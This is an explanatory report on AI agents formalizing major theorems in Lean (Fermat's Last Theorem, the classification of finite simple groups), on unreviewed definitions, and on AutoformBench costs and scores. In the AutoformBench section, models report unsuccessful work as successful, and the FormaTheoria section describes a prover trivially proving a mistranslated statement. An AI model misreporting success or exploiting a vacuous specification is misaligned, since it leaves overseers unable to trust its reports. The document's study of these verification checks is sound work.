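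The repository has a Lean proof of that chapter's main result. The lemma may not be in the code, but if the formal statement matches the chapter's theorem, the theorem would still hold even if the manuscript's lemma were wrong. The false alarm is a reason to be careful with any count of errors found in AI proofs, since some of the errors may be the reviewers' own. The objection was plausible and came with an apparent counterexample, so it could have been counted as an error if nobody had gone back to the typeset page.

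Mathematicians have also supported some of the August results without checking OpenAI's proofs. Connes's rigidity conjecture says, roughly, that certain infinite groups are determined by the von Neumann algebras built from them. OpenAI's chapter gives an infinite family of counterexamples. The mathematician Zhou separately found a pair, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if OpenAI's argument had a flaw, the conjecture would still be false, although the infinite family would be in doubt. In another chapter, OpenAI showed that approximating the closest vector problem to within a factor of n^(1/400) is hard. Song has since proved the same for n^(1/8 − ε), which implies OpenAI's bound if the two papers use matching definitions. Mathematicians can produce this kind of evidence without a formal library, but they tend to do so only for results that other people want to build on.

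The chapter most relevant to Lean coverage proves Ehrhart's volume conjecture. The conjecture gives the largest possible volume of a convex body in n dimensions that has its centre of mass at the origin and no other point with whole-number coordinates in its interior. Neither of the chapter's two reviewers found an error, but one called for major revision because they thought the treatment of several limits and asymptotic estimates from complex geometry was too compressed for anyone to verify independently.

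A specialist could not confirm the written argument in this chapter, but its main result has a Lean proof, even though one would expect little help from Mathlib in complex geometry. As with the Erdős counterexample, the theorem is much easier to state than to prove, since it mentions only convex bodies, volumes and points with whole-number coordinates. OpenAI chose to formalize all ten results, and its model produced whatever supporting theory the proofs required, so Mathlib's coverage of the subject did not decide whether this proof was formally checked.

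## Building the missing theory for Fermat's Last Theorem

A much larger test of whether AI can write missing theory also took place in August 2026. In eleven days, agents running Anthropic's model Claude formalized a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n above 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, the first correct one, rests on decades of number theory, most of which Mathlib lacked. Fermat's Last Theorem was the only theorem on Wiedijk's list of 100 that no one had yet formalized in any proof assistant.

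### What Buzzard had planned to assume

Kevin Buzzard's project to formalize the theorem in Lean began in 2024, with £1 million of British research funding over five years. The project's outline, *A Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*, describes Mathlib at the time as containing most of an undergraduate mathematics degree and parts of several master's courses. Mathlib had the definitions and basic properties of elliptic curves and modular forms, the two kinds of object that Wiles's proof connects.

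In *On the ingredients for Fermat*, Buzzard explained that his five-year goal was to reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s, not to prove it completely. He summed this up as formalizing "Wiles' paper but not the references", although he was taking a more modern route than Wiles. Richard Taylor, who had helped Wiles complete the original proof, planned almost all of that route, according to the project's public page, Imperial College London's *Fermat's Last Theorem*. The first goal was therefore a conditional formalization that assumed older results, such as Barry Mazur's theorem on elliptic curves from the 1970s.

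Claude's agents assumed none of these results, so they had to build far more theory. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* lists some of what Mathlib lacked: Hecke algebras, modular curves and their Jacobians, Néron models, Tate curves, deformation rings, and the finite flat group schemes that Grothendieck's question was about. Each is a substantial topic in graduate number theory. The agents did adapt 106 files from Buzzard's project and from an earlier Lean proof of special cases of the theorem.

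### The route of the proof

The agents followed Wiles's argument as Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor set it out in 1995. Every n above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime, so it is enough to prove the theorem for those exponents, and Fermat himself settled 4. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some odd prime p. After rearranging the three numbers if necessary, one can use them to write down an elliptic curve, the Frey curve:

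y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).

The rest of the proof shows that this curve cannot exist. Mazur's work implies that the symmetries of a certain set of its points do not split into simpler parts. Wiles's argument shows that the curve is modular, meaning that the numbers of its points modulo different primes match the coefficients of a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then gives a modular form of a particular kind at level 2, where the level is a whole number measuring the form's complexity. No form of that kind exists at level 2, so neither the curve nor the original solution can exist.

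The agents proved each of these deep theorems only in the special case the argument needs. Their main argument covers only primes from 17 upwards, as Buzzard points out in Xena's *FLT* (2026). The earlier Lean proof covers the smaller odd primes, because it applies to a class that includes every odd prime below 37.

### A tree of linked statements

In *Prove2Me*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why it doesn't work to outline a large formalization with "sorry" placeholders and have many agents replace them with proofs. Changing one lemma forces Lean to recompile every file that depends on it, and agents who edit the same files get in one another's way.

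Prove2Me, the platform they built, stores each theorem's statement separately from its proofs. Nobody can change a statement after an agent submits it. A proof can import any other statement on the platform, including one that nobody has proved yet. Chen and colleagues call such a proof a proof-sketch, and it amounts to a small conditional formalization. Other agents can then work on the imported statements without compiling the theorem that depends on them. The platform marks the theorem as proved once every statement it depends on, directly or indirectly, has a proof.

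Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the sensitivity conjecture, a result about networks shaped like high-dimensional cubes that Hao Huang proved in 2019. The top-level sketch derives Huang's theorem from three lemmas about matrices and a small helper lemma. Elsewhere in the project, an agent submitted a sketch that relied on a false statement. A second agent disproved the statement in Lean, and the first added the missing boundary condition.

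Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem did not use the Prove2Me platform. According to Anthropic, the agents had some early success but then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The team then switched to Prove2Me, which gave the agents a shared map of what remained to be proved and a way to search for existing results by their descriptions in ordinary language.

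The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* goes beyond the evidence when it describes the platform as the only thing that changed between failure and success. The successful run could also draw on the failed attempts, which supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines apart from boilerplate, or roughly 700,000 lines. Anthropic did not report a controlled comparison with and without the platform. Chen and colleagues say that in their own projects they cannot separate the effect of the platform from that of better models.

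### Eleven days of proofs and false lemmas

The run started in the early hours of August 7, and the platform marked the theorem as proved at about 10 pm on August 17. Dozens of agents worked in parallel, writing statements, reviewing one another's statements and proving them. People wrote no mathematics or Lean apart from the one-line goal, but they sometimes suggested priorities, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon."

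The agents were poor at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, but they finished the argument that evening. On the tenth day, an agent took just over two hours to complete a step for which the plan had allowed weeks. The agent explained that one of its earlier proofs already contained most of the difficult part.

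Before working on a statement, the agents usually had others check that it was true, because a proof sketch that relies on a false statement cannot be completed. On the last evening, one agent objected to a lemma that another had reviewed and approved. The reviewer had started from an equation saying that two maps agree after multiplication by r, and had cancelled the r, which is not always valid. On a 12-hour clock, for instance, doubling 1 o'clock and doubling 7 o'clock both give 2 o'clock. Similarly, the two maps could differ by a point that multiplication by r sends to zero. The reviewer rechecked its reasoning, agreed that the lemma was false and decided to post a correction.

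That morning, an agent had reported that it had approved another false lemma. A second reviewer had found a counterexample by calculating a case that the agent had only argued about in general terms.

Lean would have rejected any proof of these false lemmas, so they could waste the agents' time but could not invalidate the final theorem. Excerpts that Anthropic published from the agents' reasoning show that AI reviewers sometimes approve false lemmas. Claude chose most of the excerpts, and Anthropic did not count how many false statements the reviewers caught or missed, so the excerpts don't show how often this happens.

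### Size and cost

| Measure | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Theorems in the final proof | 29,511 |
| Supporting lemmas inside the proof files | About 533,000 |
| Lines of Lean | About 13 million |
| Lines without generated boilerplate | About 10.5 million |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion |

The proof is more than five times as long as Mathlib and about eleven times as long as the complete formalization of the Erdős counterexample. But the agents wrote less new theory than this length suggests. They proved each statement in isolation, so they often proved the same small fact more than once. According to Claude's own assessment, which Anthropic published, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of declarations elsewhere in the project. One basic lemma appears in over 300 files.

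Anthropic reports the number of tokens, the units of text that a language model produces, but not the cost in dollars. The Next Web estimated the cost at $300,000, or about $10 per theorem, by multiplying the six billion tokens by a comparable model's list price of $50 per million. This is only a rough guide, because it leaves out the text that the agents read and Anthropic does not pay list price to run its own model. Buzzard wondered in his post whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million grant.

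### Checking 13 million lines

Prove2Me's "proved" mark was not enough to establish the theorem, because the platform checks each proof against only the statements it imports. If theorem A relied on theorem B and B relied on A, both proofs could pass even though neither theorem had been established. When someone on the team asked whether the whole theorem had now been formalized, a Claude agent replied that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

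The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform. They planned to confirm during this recheck that the links between theorems never run in a circle. A day later, the team built everything as a single Lean project, set up to fail if the final theorem depended on a "sorry" or on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms. They then ran Comparator, which replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel, and nanoda, the independently written kernel. They had patched nanoda to run faster without changing its rules for accepting a proof.

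Anthropic measured a clean build at 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory. Buzzard compiled the code and ran Comparator himself, and found that compilation took nearly 20 times as long as for Mathlib, even with 96 cores. Anthropic also gave him access to a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory, but Lean could still be slow when he moved between files. Although anyone can download the proof, few mathematicians have a computer that could check all of it in a day.

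Buzzard also looked for signs that the agents had exploited a bug in Lean. The Next Web reports that he had an AI agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. It found about 100 lines, which set up a shortcut for writing proofs. He concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely, partly because the code plainly developed the mathematics the proof needs.

### A theorem that anyone can read

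Confirming that the statement matches the theorem is easy compared with running these checks. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) reproduces the headline statement, which corrects Buzzard's faulty version of the theorem by requiring a, b and c to be positive. The project also derives Mathlib's version of the theorem from this one, and Comparator confirmed that the statement matches a reference file that imports only Mathlib.

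As in the complete Erdős proof, the new definitions appear only inside the argument, so a reader can be sure of what Lean has proved without knowing how the agents defined a modular curve or a Hecke algebra.

Most of the *Annals* theorems that Browning and colleagues rated would be harder to audit, because Mathlib lacks definitions needed to state them. If Claude's agents had set out to prove Ribet's theorem for its own sake, a reader would have had to check many of the new definitions before knowing what Lean had verified.

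Asher had one AI agent compare selected results in the code with the published papers and a second check its findings. The exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor defines modular elliptic curves geometrically. The Lean definition instead requires a modular form whose coefficients match counts of the curve's points at suitable primes. Deriving the geometric definition from the Lean one takes a further theorem, which Asher's audit did not find in the code.

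None of the differences that Asher investigated was a mathematical error, and they do not affect the final result, but they matter to anyone who wants to cite the intermediate theorems. The project's documentation warns that none of its restricted versions of the famous theorems "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem".

### What Buzzard thinks has changed

In his Xena post, Buzzard writes that the formalization "tells us essentially nothing" about the mathematics. He was already 99.9% sure the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was correct, and he thinks most number theorists were 100% sure. As far as he can tell, the code faithfully follows the early literature and adds nothing to it.

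He was impressed that a group of AI agents could formalize thousands of pages of mathematics in eleven days. He expects that mathematicians will start to formalize current research as they produce it, and that refereeing will become much less painful. He is particularly interested in the Langlands program, a large set of results and conjectures linking number theory to other fields. Some papers in his area rely on results that are "known to the experts", and formalization would show exactly what those papers assume.

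Buzzard's own project is still adding basic objects from modern number theory to Mathlib, as he promised his funders. He also promised an interactive document to help people explore the modern proof. Anthropic's agents formalized the older proof, and Buzzard doubts that the company will write a guide to the modern one.

### Whether new AI proofs would be as easy to formalize

The Fermat run is strong evidence that AI systems can build missing theory on demand, at least when the theory already exists on paper. Sol had done the same for class field theory in June, on a smaller scale. Such projects can also cost less than this one. Anthropic reports that researchers with three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

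The agents could also depart from a planned argument when it did not suit Lean. While working on Mazur's theorem, one agent had to classify certain objects on a curve made of two lines glued together at several points. It got stuck with a geometric approach, so it used an algebraic theorem of John Milnor's that describes how to glue such objects together. An AI system that can find other arguments like this may be able to handle a new proof that leaves out steps, provided the steps are true.

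However, the agents had the advantage of knowing that the theorem was true and that experts had examined its proof for three decades. They used the literature to check their own work. On the eighth day, an agent calculated that a certain symmetry of a modular curve leaves every point in a special set in place. This contradicted a proposition in Ribet's 1990 paper, so the agent repeated the calculation and found that it had missed a twist that moves some of the points. Agents writing a new proof have no earlier paper against which to check its central argument.

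The history of Wiles's proof shows how valuable that checking can be. Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. Two months into an intensive review by several mathematicians, one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed another year to repair it, first alone and then with Taylor. If Claude's agents had worked from the 1993 version, they might have proved everything except the statement at the gap, without knowing whether that statement was false. They instead used an exposition written after the repair.

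Errors can remain in the mathematical literature despite decades of use. In December 2024, Buzzard's project reported a gap in the published foundations of crystalline cohomology, a theory for studying polynomial equations modulo a prime. Contributors formalizing the theory found that a proof from the 1960s relied on an incorrect lemma. Specialists did not doubt the theory, which mathematicians had used successfully for decades, and they soon found a way to repair the proof. A similar error in a new AI proof would be more worrying, because the result would have no record of successful use to suggest that it was true anyway.

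Some new AI proofs have nevertheless passed a formal check without any such history, including OpenAI's proofs of its zeta function result and the Unique Games Conjecture. But OpenAI has not said how many other proofs its models failed to formalize, or whether those attempts failed because theory was missing from the library or because a step in the proof was wrong.

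## Statements that rest on unreviewed definitions

The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check because it is only about whole numbers. When a theorem is about objects that Mathlib does not define, someone also has to write the definitions, and increasingly an AI system does this. If those definitions are wrong, an audit can fail even though every proof compiles, because Lean has checked a different theorem from the one people think it has.

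### What the Hodge conjecture needs

The Hodge conjecture, which lay behind OpenAI's three withdrawn papers, is about smooth shapes defined by polynomial equations over the complex numbers. Topologists assign to such a shape X a series of vector spaces called its cohomology, which record features such as holes. Every smaller polynomial shape Z inside X has a class, written [Z], in the cohomology. These classes always satisfy a certain condition on differential forms, and any class with rational coefficients that satisfies the condition is called a Hodge class. As Voisin (2025), in *Hodge and Generalized Hodge Conjectures*, explains, the conjecture is that every Hodge class is a sum

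q₁[Z₁] + q₂[Z₂] + … + qₘ[Zₘ]

for some smaller shapes Z₁, …, Zₘ and rational numbers q₁, …, qₘ.

The cycle class map takes Z to [Z], and without it the sum has no meaning. *The Cycle Map*, a set of lecture notes, constructs the map before stating the conjecture. Integrating a suitable differential form over Z gives a number, and a theorem called Poincaré duality turns this rule for assigning numbers to forms into a cohomology class. Constructing the map this way in Lean would require cohomology, differential forms, integration over shapes that may have sharp points, and the duality theorem.

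In July 2019 Kevin Buzzard asked on the Lean forum how far away a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture was (Buzzard 2019, *The Hodge Conjecture*). Sébastien Gouëzel replied that it was "quite far", since Lean had smooth manifolds but no cohomology. By November 2026 a proposed statement had been submitted to Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, a public repository of open problems and related results stated in Lean. It relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

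A small mistake in those lines could change the problem. Michael Atiyah and Friedrich Hirzebruch proved the conjecture false for integer coefficients, according to the official description from the Clay Mathematics Institute (2022). If the Lean code used integers throughout instead of rational numbers, an AI system could give a valid proof that the formal statement is false, and a careless reader would conclude that it had disproved the Hodge conjecture. A different mistake might make every cohomology space zero. The only Hodge class would then be 0, which is an empty sum, and the formal statement would have a one-line proof.

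### The definitions in the classification of finite simple groups

A finite simple group is a building block for finite groups, much as a prime number is for whole numbers. The classification theorem lists them all: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, sixteen infinite families called groups of Lie type, and 26 others, called sporadic groups.

Axiom announced a complete Lean proof on October 26. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments, besides many typographical errors and dropped hypotheses. The most substantial problem was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where Axiom's proof takes a different route.

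The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups is in Tau Ceti, a Lean library. AI systems write and review the library's code, and humans write the plans and review criteria. Buzzard reports on the Xena blog that the file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines from more than 900 Tau Ceti files. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, most of which are not in Mathlib.

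It is unclear whether any human has carefully read the 5,600 lines. Tau Ceti's AI reviewers are told to look for wrongly formalized or vacuous statements, but the library's introduction calls AI-written definitions "a priori, untrustworthy" (Tau Ceti). *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Axiom's project page (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues), credits eight people as mathematical contributors, and some of them may have checked definitions. In November, Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the sporadic groups.

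Definitions of sporadic groups are hard to check by eye. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) wrote an earlier Lean statement of the classification by hand, without a proof. He used presentations to define most of the six sporadic groups that do not occur inside the largest one, the Monster. A presentation is a list of generators and the equations they satisfy. For example, one generator x with the equation x⁵ = 1 gives the cyclic group of order 5. If someone adds x³ = 1 by mistake, then x = x⁶ · x⁻⁵ = 1, and the group has only one element. A presentation of a sporadic group is much longer, and a reader may not be able to tell whether a wrong exponent has collapsed the group. In a 2024 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Mario Carneiro argued for keeping such definitions small, so that as few proofs as possible would depend on large objects.

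### Two wrong definitions that Lean would accept

*Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) gives a simple example of how a definition can change what a theorem is about. Suppose a library defines "IsPrime" to mean a prime number greater than 3. Someone can then prove that every such number leaves remainder 1 or 5 when divided by 6, since any other remainder would make it divisible by 2 or 3. The proof is correct, but a reader who takes "IsPrime" to mean prime will wrongly conclude that the result also holds for 2 and 3.

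A wrong definition could also make the classification of finite simple groups trivial. Groups of Lie type come from particular groups of matrices over finite fields. If the code instead allowed any group of matrices over a finite field, every finite simple group would count as being of Lie type, and the classification would have a one-paragraph proof. This is because every finite group is, up to relabelling, a group of such matrices. In a group with n elements, multiplying by any one element rearranges all n of them, and an n × n matrix of 0s and 1s can record the rearrangement.

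Lean would accept that paragraph, once formalized. So would Comparator, if the challenge file used the same wrong definition.

### A trivial theorem in FormaTheoria

A similar mistake occurred in another project on finite simple groups. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI workflow that had produced more than 994,000 lines of Lean in about seven months. The code covers several major components of the classification, up to the Bender–Suzuki theorem, which classifies the simple groups that contain a special kind of subgroup. It does not yet cover the full classification.

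The workflow mistranslated theorem 12.6 from a book by Thomas Peterfalvi. It put the theorem's conclusions into a package of data that the formal theorem took as an assumption. The formal theorem therefore assumed what it was supposed to prove, and the workflow's prover gave a trivial proof. The mistake became apparent only when the prover tried to use the theorem in the proof of 12.16 and had to supply the package, which meant proving the conclusions first. Another agent then compared the statement with its intended use and corrected it.

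This kind of correction depends on later theorems. Tau Ceti's introduction expresses a similar hope that people will come to trust its definitions as they prove more theorems with them. But a project's last theorem has no later theorems to expose a faulty definition. If theorem 12.6 had been the project's final goal, the prover would have stopped after a trivial proof, with no sign that anything was wrong.

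In FormaTheoria, a separate AI reviewer compares each translation with its source, and problems the agents cannot resolve go to humans. The reviewer sent back 11 of the 14 sections in the first part of Peterfalvi's book at least once. In a pilot test on ten items, six translations were correct without review, nine with the reviewer's feedback, and all ten after the system had improved its review criteria. Ten items are too few for a reliable error rate, and Nie and colleagues caution that an accepted section may still contain wrong choices.

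### Reading the definitions

The most direct way to test definitions is for an expert to read them. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), Lean experts who also know the relevant mathematics must review every contribution to that repository. If the Hodge statement is accepted there, its definitions should therefore have had this review. Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups apparently have not had such human review.

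Reading helps most when the reviewer knows what to look for. Under the audit procedure in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, a statement is unfaithful if it adds hypotheses that are not in the source paper, changes quantifiers or weakens the conclusion. Software can also make definitions quicker to find. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of papers that AI systems have formalized, lets readers click from a statement to the definitions behind it. The site still carries a warning that humans need to verify that the statements are faithful.

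Human reviewers also miss errors. Contributors to the Formal Conjectures repository, which now holds 7,559 statements, have fixed 291 incorrect ones. In the *Annals* project, AI audits found mistakes in 11 of 50 statements that human reviewers had already approved. Most of those statements are far shorter than the definitions behind the Hodge conjecture, so a reviewer who read 10,000 lines carefully once would probably miss some errors.

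### Proving known facts about the new objects

A definition should also have the properties that mathematicians expect. Formal Conjectures encourages contributors to prove small test theorems about any new definition, and tests and basic facts make up 36.4% of its statements. Trying to prove that a sphere has nonzero cohomology in degree 2 would expose the faulty version of the Hodge conjecture in which all cohomology is zero, because the proof would fail. But the tests have to include edge cases. Guu's "IsPrime" gives the right answer for 5, 7 and 9, and only a test on 2 or 3 would reveal the problem.

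AI provers can look for such failures without a list of tests. DeepMind's prover AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove statements across the repository, and most of the results that people inspect reveal incorrect statements. This works best when the mistake makes a statement easy to prove or disprove.

A finite simple group has one especially informative property, the number of its elements, known as its order. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves that each is simple and has the right order. The smallest has 7,920 elements. Given the classification, two finite simple groups of the same order are the same group, apart from two kinds of exception:

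- The alternating group on eight symbols and the matrix group PSL₃(4) both have 20,160 elements.
- Two of the infinite families, B and C, contain pairs of different groups with equal orders.

No sporadic group has the same order as another simple group. If someone proves that Tau Ceti's version of a sporadic group is simple and has the right order, it must be the right group, however obscure its definition. This argument relies on the classification of finite simple groups as mathematicians proved it on paper, so it does not assume that Axiom's formal statement is correct.

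Höhn's proofs are about his own constructions, so they do not directly test the definitions in Tau Ceti. They also leave out 11 sporadic groups, including the Monster.

### Comparing independent definitions

If two people separately define the same object, a mistake in only one definition would normally make it impossible to prove the two equivalent. FormaTheoria had to prove such an equivalence for a class of subgroups in the proof that every finite group of odd order can be built from cyclic groups of prime order. One source book requires a condition to hold for every complement of a certain subgroup, and another requires it for at least one. The prover showed that the definitions are equivalent using a theorem that all these complements are conjugate, meaning that for any two of them, some symmetry of the group carries one to the other.

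The same two books also show a limit of this test. In another part of the definition, both make the same typographical error, naming the whole group M instead of its subgroup H, so comparing them could not have revealed it. People found the error when they investigated why the workflow had got stuck on a proof that used the definition. Two AI-written definitions could also share a mistake if the systems copied the same source.

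For the Monster, Guu has connected two separate Lean projects. One defines the moonshine module, an infinite-dimensional algebraic structure, and the other, Axiom's repository, defines a group called MonsterGroup. Guu proved that the symmetries of the moonshine module form a group isomorphic to MonsterGroup, as expected from the literature. The two projects used different coordinates for the Griess algebra, a 196,884-dimensional algebra used to construct the Monster, so Guu had to prove that the two versions match, including their multiplication rules.

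The isomorphism is good evidence that MonsterGroup is defined correctly, but Guu warns that an isomorphism alone does not show that either group is defined correctly. If mistakes had reduced both groups to a single element, they would still be isomorphic. Proving that MonsterGroup has the Monster's order, roughly 8 × 10⁵³, would rule that out.

### When a hard proof supports its own statement

Buzzard considers Axiom's proof "by far the strongest evidence" that the classification is correctly stated in Lean. The proof is evidence for this because many of the mistakes one would worry about would make the formal statement false. For example, if the code defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The statement would then be false, and Axiom's agents could not have proved it.

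Suppose that the formal definitions of the infinite families are right, and that each of the 26 sporadic entries defines one particular group. The 26 known sporadic groups differ from one another and from every member of the infinite families. Axiom's theorem implies that each of them is on the formal list, so each must match one of the sporadic entries. Since there are 26 of each, every entry must be a genuine sporadic group. The only remaining possible mistake is that some names are swapped, which would not affect the classification but would mislead anyone who later used one of the groups by name.

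The argument fails if the list is too generous. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list, so adding groups makes it easier to prove. Some additions are harmless. Höhn shows, for instance, that the matrix groups PSL₂(2) and PSL₂(3) are not simple, and including them by mistake would not make the theorem less useful. But if "Lie type" included every matrix group over a finite field, the theorem would have almost no content, and the sporadic entries could be anything.

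Proving that every group on the list is simple would not fully solve this problem, because the code might define a group of Lie type as any *simple* group of matrices over a finite field. Every group on the list would then be simple, and the classification would still be trivial. Proving a formula for the order of each group is a better safeguard, because the formula determines the group's size for each choice of parameters. Höhn has proved such formulas for his versions of six of the sixteen Lie-type families.

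The length of Axiom's proof is further evidence that no such shortcut exists. FormaTheoria's prover used a trivial proof of theorem 12.6 when one was available, while Axiom's agents wrote 43.1 million lines following the published argument. But the agents may have had a plan to follow and not looked for a shortcut, so someone should still read the definitions of the infinite families.

For the Hodge conjecture, the same reasoning could lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose one thinks a formal statement of the conjecture has an 80% chance of being correct, a 10% chance of being false by mistake, and a 10% chance of being trivially true by mistake. Suppose also that an AI system would certainly prove the trivial version. The system then proves the statement.

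| Chance that AI would prove a correct statement | Chance that the statement is correct, after a proof |
|---|---|
| 90% (a theorem with a known proof) | 88% |
| 5% (a very hard open problem) | 29% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why proving a known theorem is reassuring, while a surprise proof of an open problem is a reason to recheck the definitions. The second figure would be higher if the proof were long and used deep mathematics that a trivial statement would not need.

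### How much is left for humans to read

Humans need to read only the main statement and the chain of definitions connecting it to Mathlib. The length of that chain varies greatly.

| Theorem or conjecture | Subject | What to check beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Number theory | No new definitions |
| Morgan–Mullen conjecture | Finite fields | Four short definitions and two assumed theorems |
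| Classification of finite simple groups | Group theory | About 5,600 lines |
| Hodge conjecture | Algebraic geometry | Definitions within more than 10,000 lines |

The entry for the Morgan–Mullen conjecture comes from *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026). Buzzard does not say how many of the lines for the Hodge conjecture are definitions, so the Hodge conjecture may need less reading than the classification.

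For the classification, a human reader's time is probably best spent checking the definitions of the infinite families and confirming that each sporadic entry defines a single group. If the definitions of the families are right, Axiom's proof largely checks those of the 26 sporadic groups. The Hodge conjecture has no proof that could check its definitions in this way, so they need closer reading and more test theorems.

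Over half of the statements in Formal Conjectures are in number theory or combinatorics, and only 180 are in algebraic geometry. lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* uses a benchmark limited to problems that can be stated mostly with Mathlib's definitions, plus perhaps a page of setup. This limit excludes problems like the Hodge conjecture, so success on the leaderboard is little evidence of how well AI systems write long chains of definitions.

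Reviewers can reduce the burden by checking a statement before anyone claims to have proved it. When news of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture came out, Formal Conjectures already had a statement of the conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. A formal proof of the counterexample could use that statement, so nobody had to trust definitions written by whoever produced the proof. Reviewers could also check a statement of the Hodge conjecture in advance.

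A review covers only the version the reviewer read. Guu had to move one of his two projects to newer versions of Lean and Mathlib before he could connect them. He notes that such a change can alter a definition's meaning even if everything still compiles. He calls the accumulation of unreviewed definitions "semantic debt", because later work builds on them before anyone has checked what they mean.

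## The cost of building missing theory, measured by AutoformBench

The formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Erdős counterexample show that AI agents can write theory that Mathlib lacks. But each is a single success, and nobody has published a count of similar attempts that failed. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by Meta, provides such a count on a smaller scale. The team chose 341 theorems that it expected to need more than Mathlib, gave them to nine AI models to prove in Lean, and recorded what each attempt cost.

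### How the benchmark works

The theorems come from 24 sources, mostly notes for advanced courses at MIT. Arnal and colleagues looked for results that Mathlib doesn't directly cover but that are close enough to its contents for a model to make progress in one run. Experts with at least PhD-level training wrote each theorem's statement in Lean, along with any definitions it needed, and other experts reviewed their work. A model starts with the finished statement and only has to supply the proof, which can include any number of new definitions and lemmas.

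Each model could search Mathlib, edit files, and run Lean and see its error messages, but it had no internet access. It also received the relevant part of the textbook, including the informal proof, and could spend up to $200 per task at its provider's list prices. When the model stopped, software copied its work into a fresh version of the task. Comparator then checked whether the work proved the original statement, and nanoda checked the proof again. These checks rejected ten solutions that the models had reported as successful, out of 2,969 final reports.

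Of the 341 tasks, 230 have a single "hole", or missing proof. The other 111 have between 2 and 59 holes, and a model gets credit for a task only if it fills every hole.

### What the models solved

| Model | Tasks solved | Share of 341 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 53% |
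| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 44% |

There were 129 tasks that all nine models solved and 59 that none did. The same tasks tended to be hard for all the models. In 30 of the 36 pairs of models, the one with the higher score solved at least 95% of the tasks the other solved. Chance also had little effect on the results. Sol and Gemini each attempted a sample of 72 tasks three times, and each got the same result in all three runs on 69 of them.

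Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 66 tasks that no other model could. The other eight models together solved 216.

Scores are much higher on ProofBench, a similar test that was not built around missing theory. Epoch AI describes it as a set of graduate and advanced undergraduate problems, each with a vetted Lean statement. On October 29, Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) listed four systems that had solved every problem, at average costs of $0.56 to $9.35 per problem. Claude Opus 5 solved 99% of the ProofBench problems, at $1.79 each, and 62% of the AutoformBench tasks. The theorems in AutoformBench may also be harder in other ways, so missing theory may not explain the whole difference.

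### Dollars, tokens and giving up

The 3,069 runs cost $125,606 in total, or about $41 each. Successful runs averaged $28 and failed ones $57. Failed runs accounted for 62% of the total, including nearly $30,000 spent on the 59 tasks that no model solved. With failures included, the cost was about $74 per successful run.

The price depends heavily on the model. DeepSeek's runs cost about $4,000 for all 341 tasks, or $22 for each one it solved. DeepSeek was the cheapest on 85 of the 129 tasks that every model solved. Astra typically cost 2.7 times as much as the cheapest model for the same task, but it usually needed the fewest steps.

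Arnal and colleagues are less clear about token use. They write in one passage that even the best models need tens of millions of tokens to solve half the tasks, and in another that most frontier models need hundreds of millions.

Only 42 of the 1,369 failed runs used up their $200 budget. In all the others, the model gave up. In slides about an earlier project to formalize textbooks, Meta (2026) used the term "infrastructure panic" for agents' tendency to give up easily once they find that theory is missing. AutoformBench therefore instructs models to expect missing lemmas and to write them. If a model gives up before spending 10% of its budget, the software normally prompts it to continue.

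| Model | Tasks on which it had to continue | Later solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 199 | 41 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 198 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 134 | 0 |

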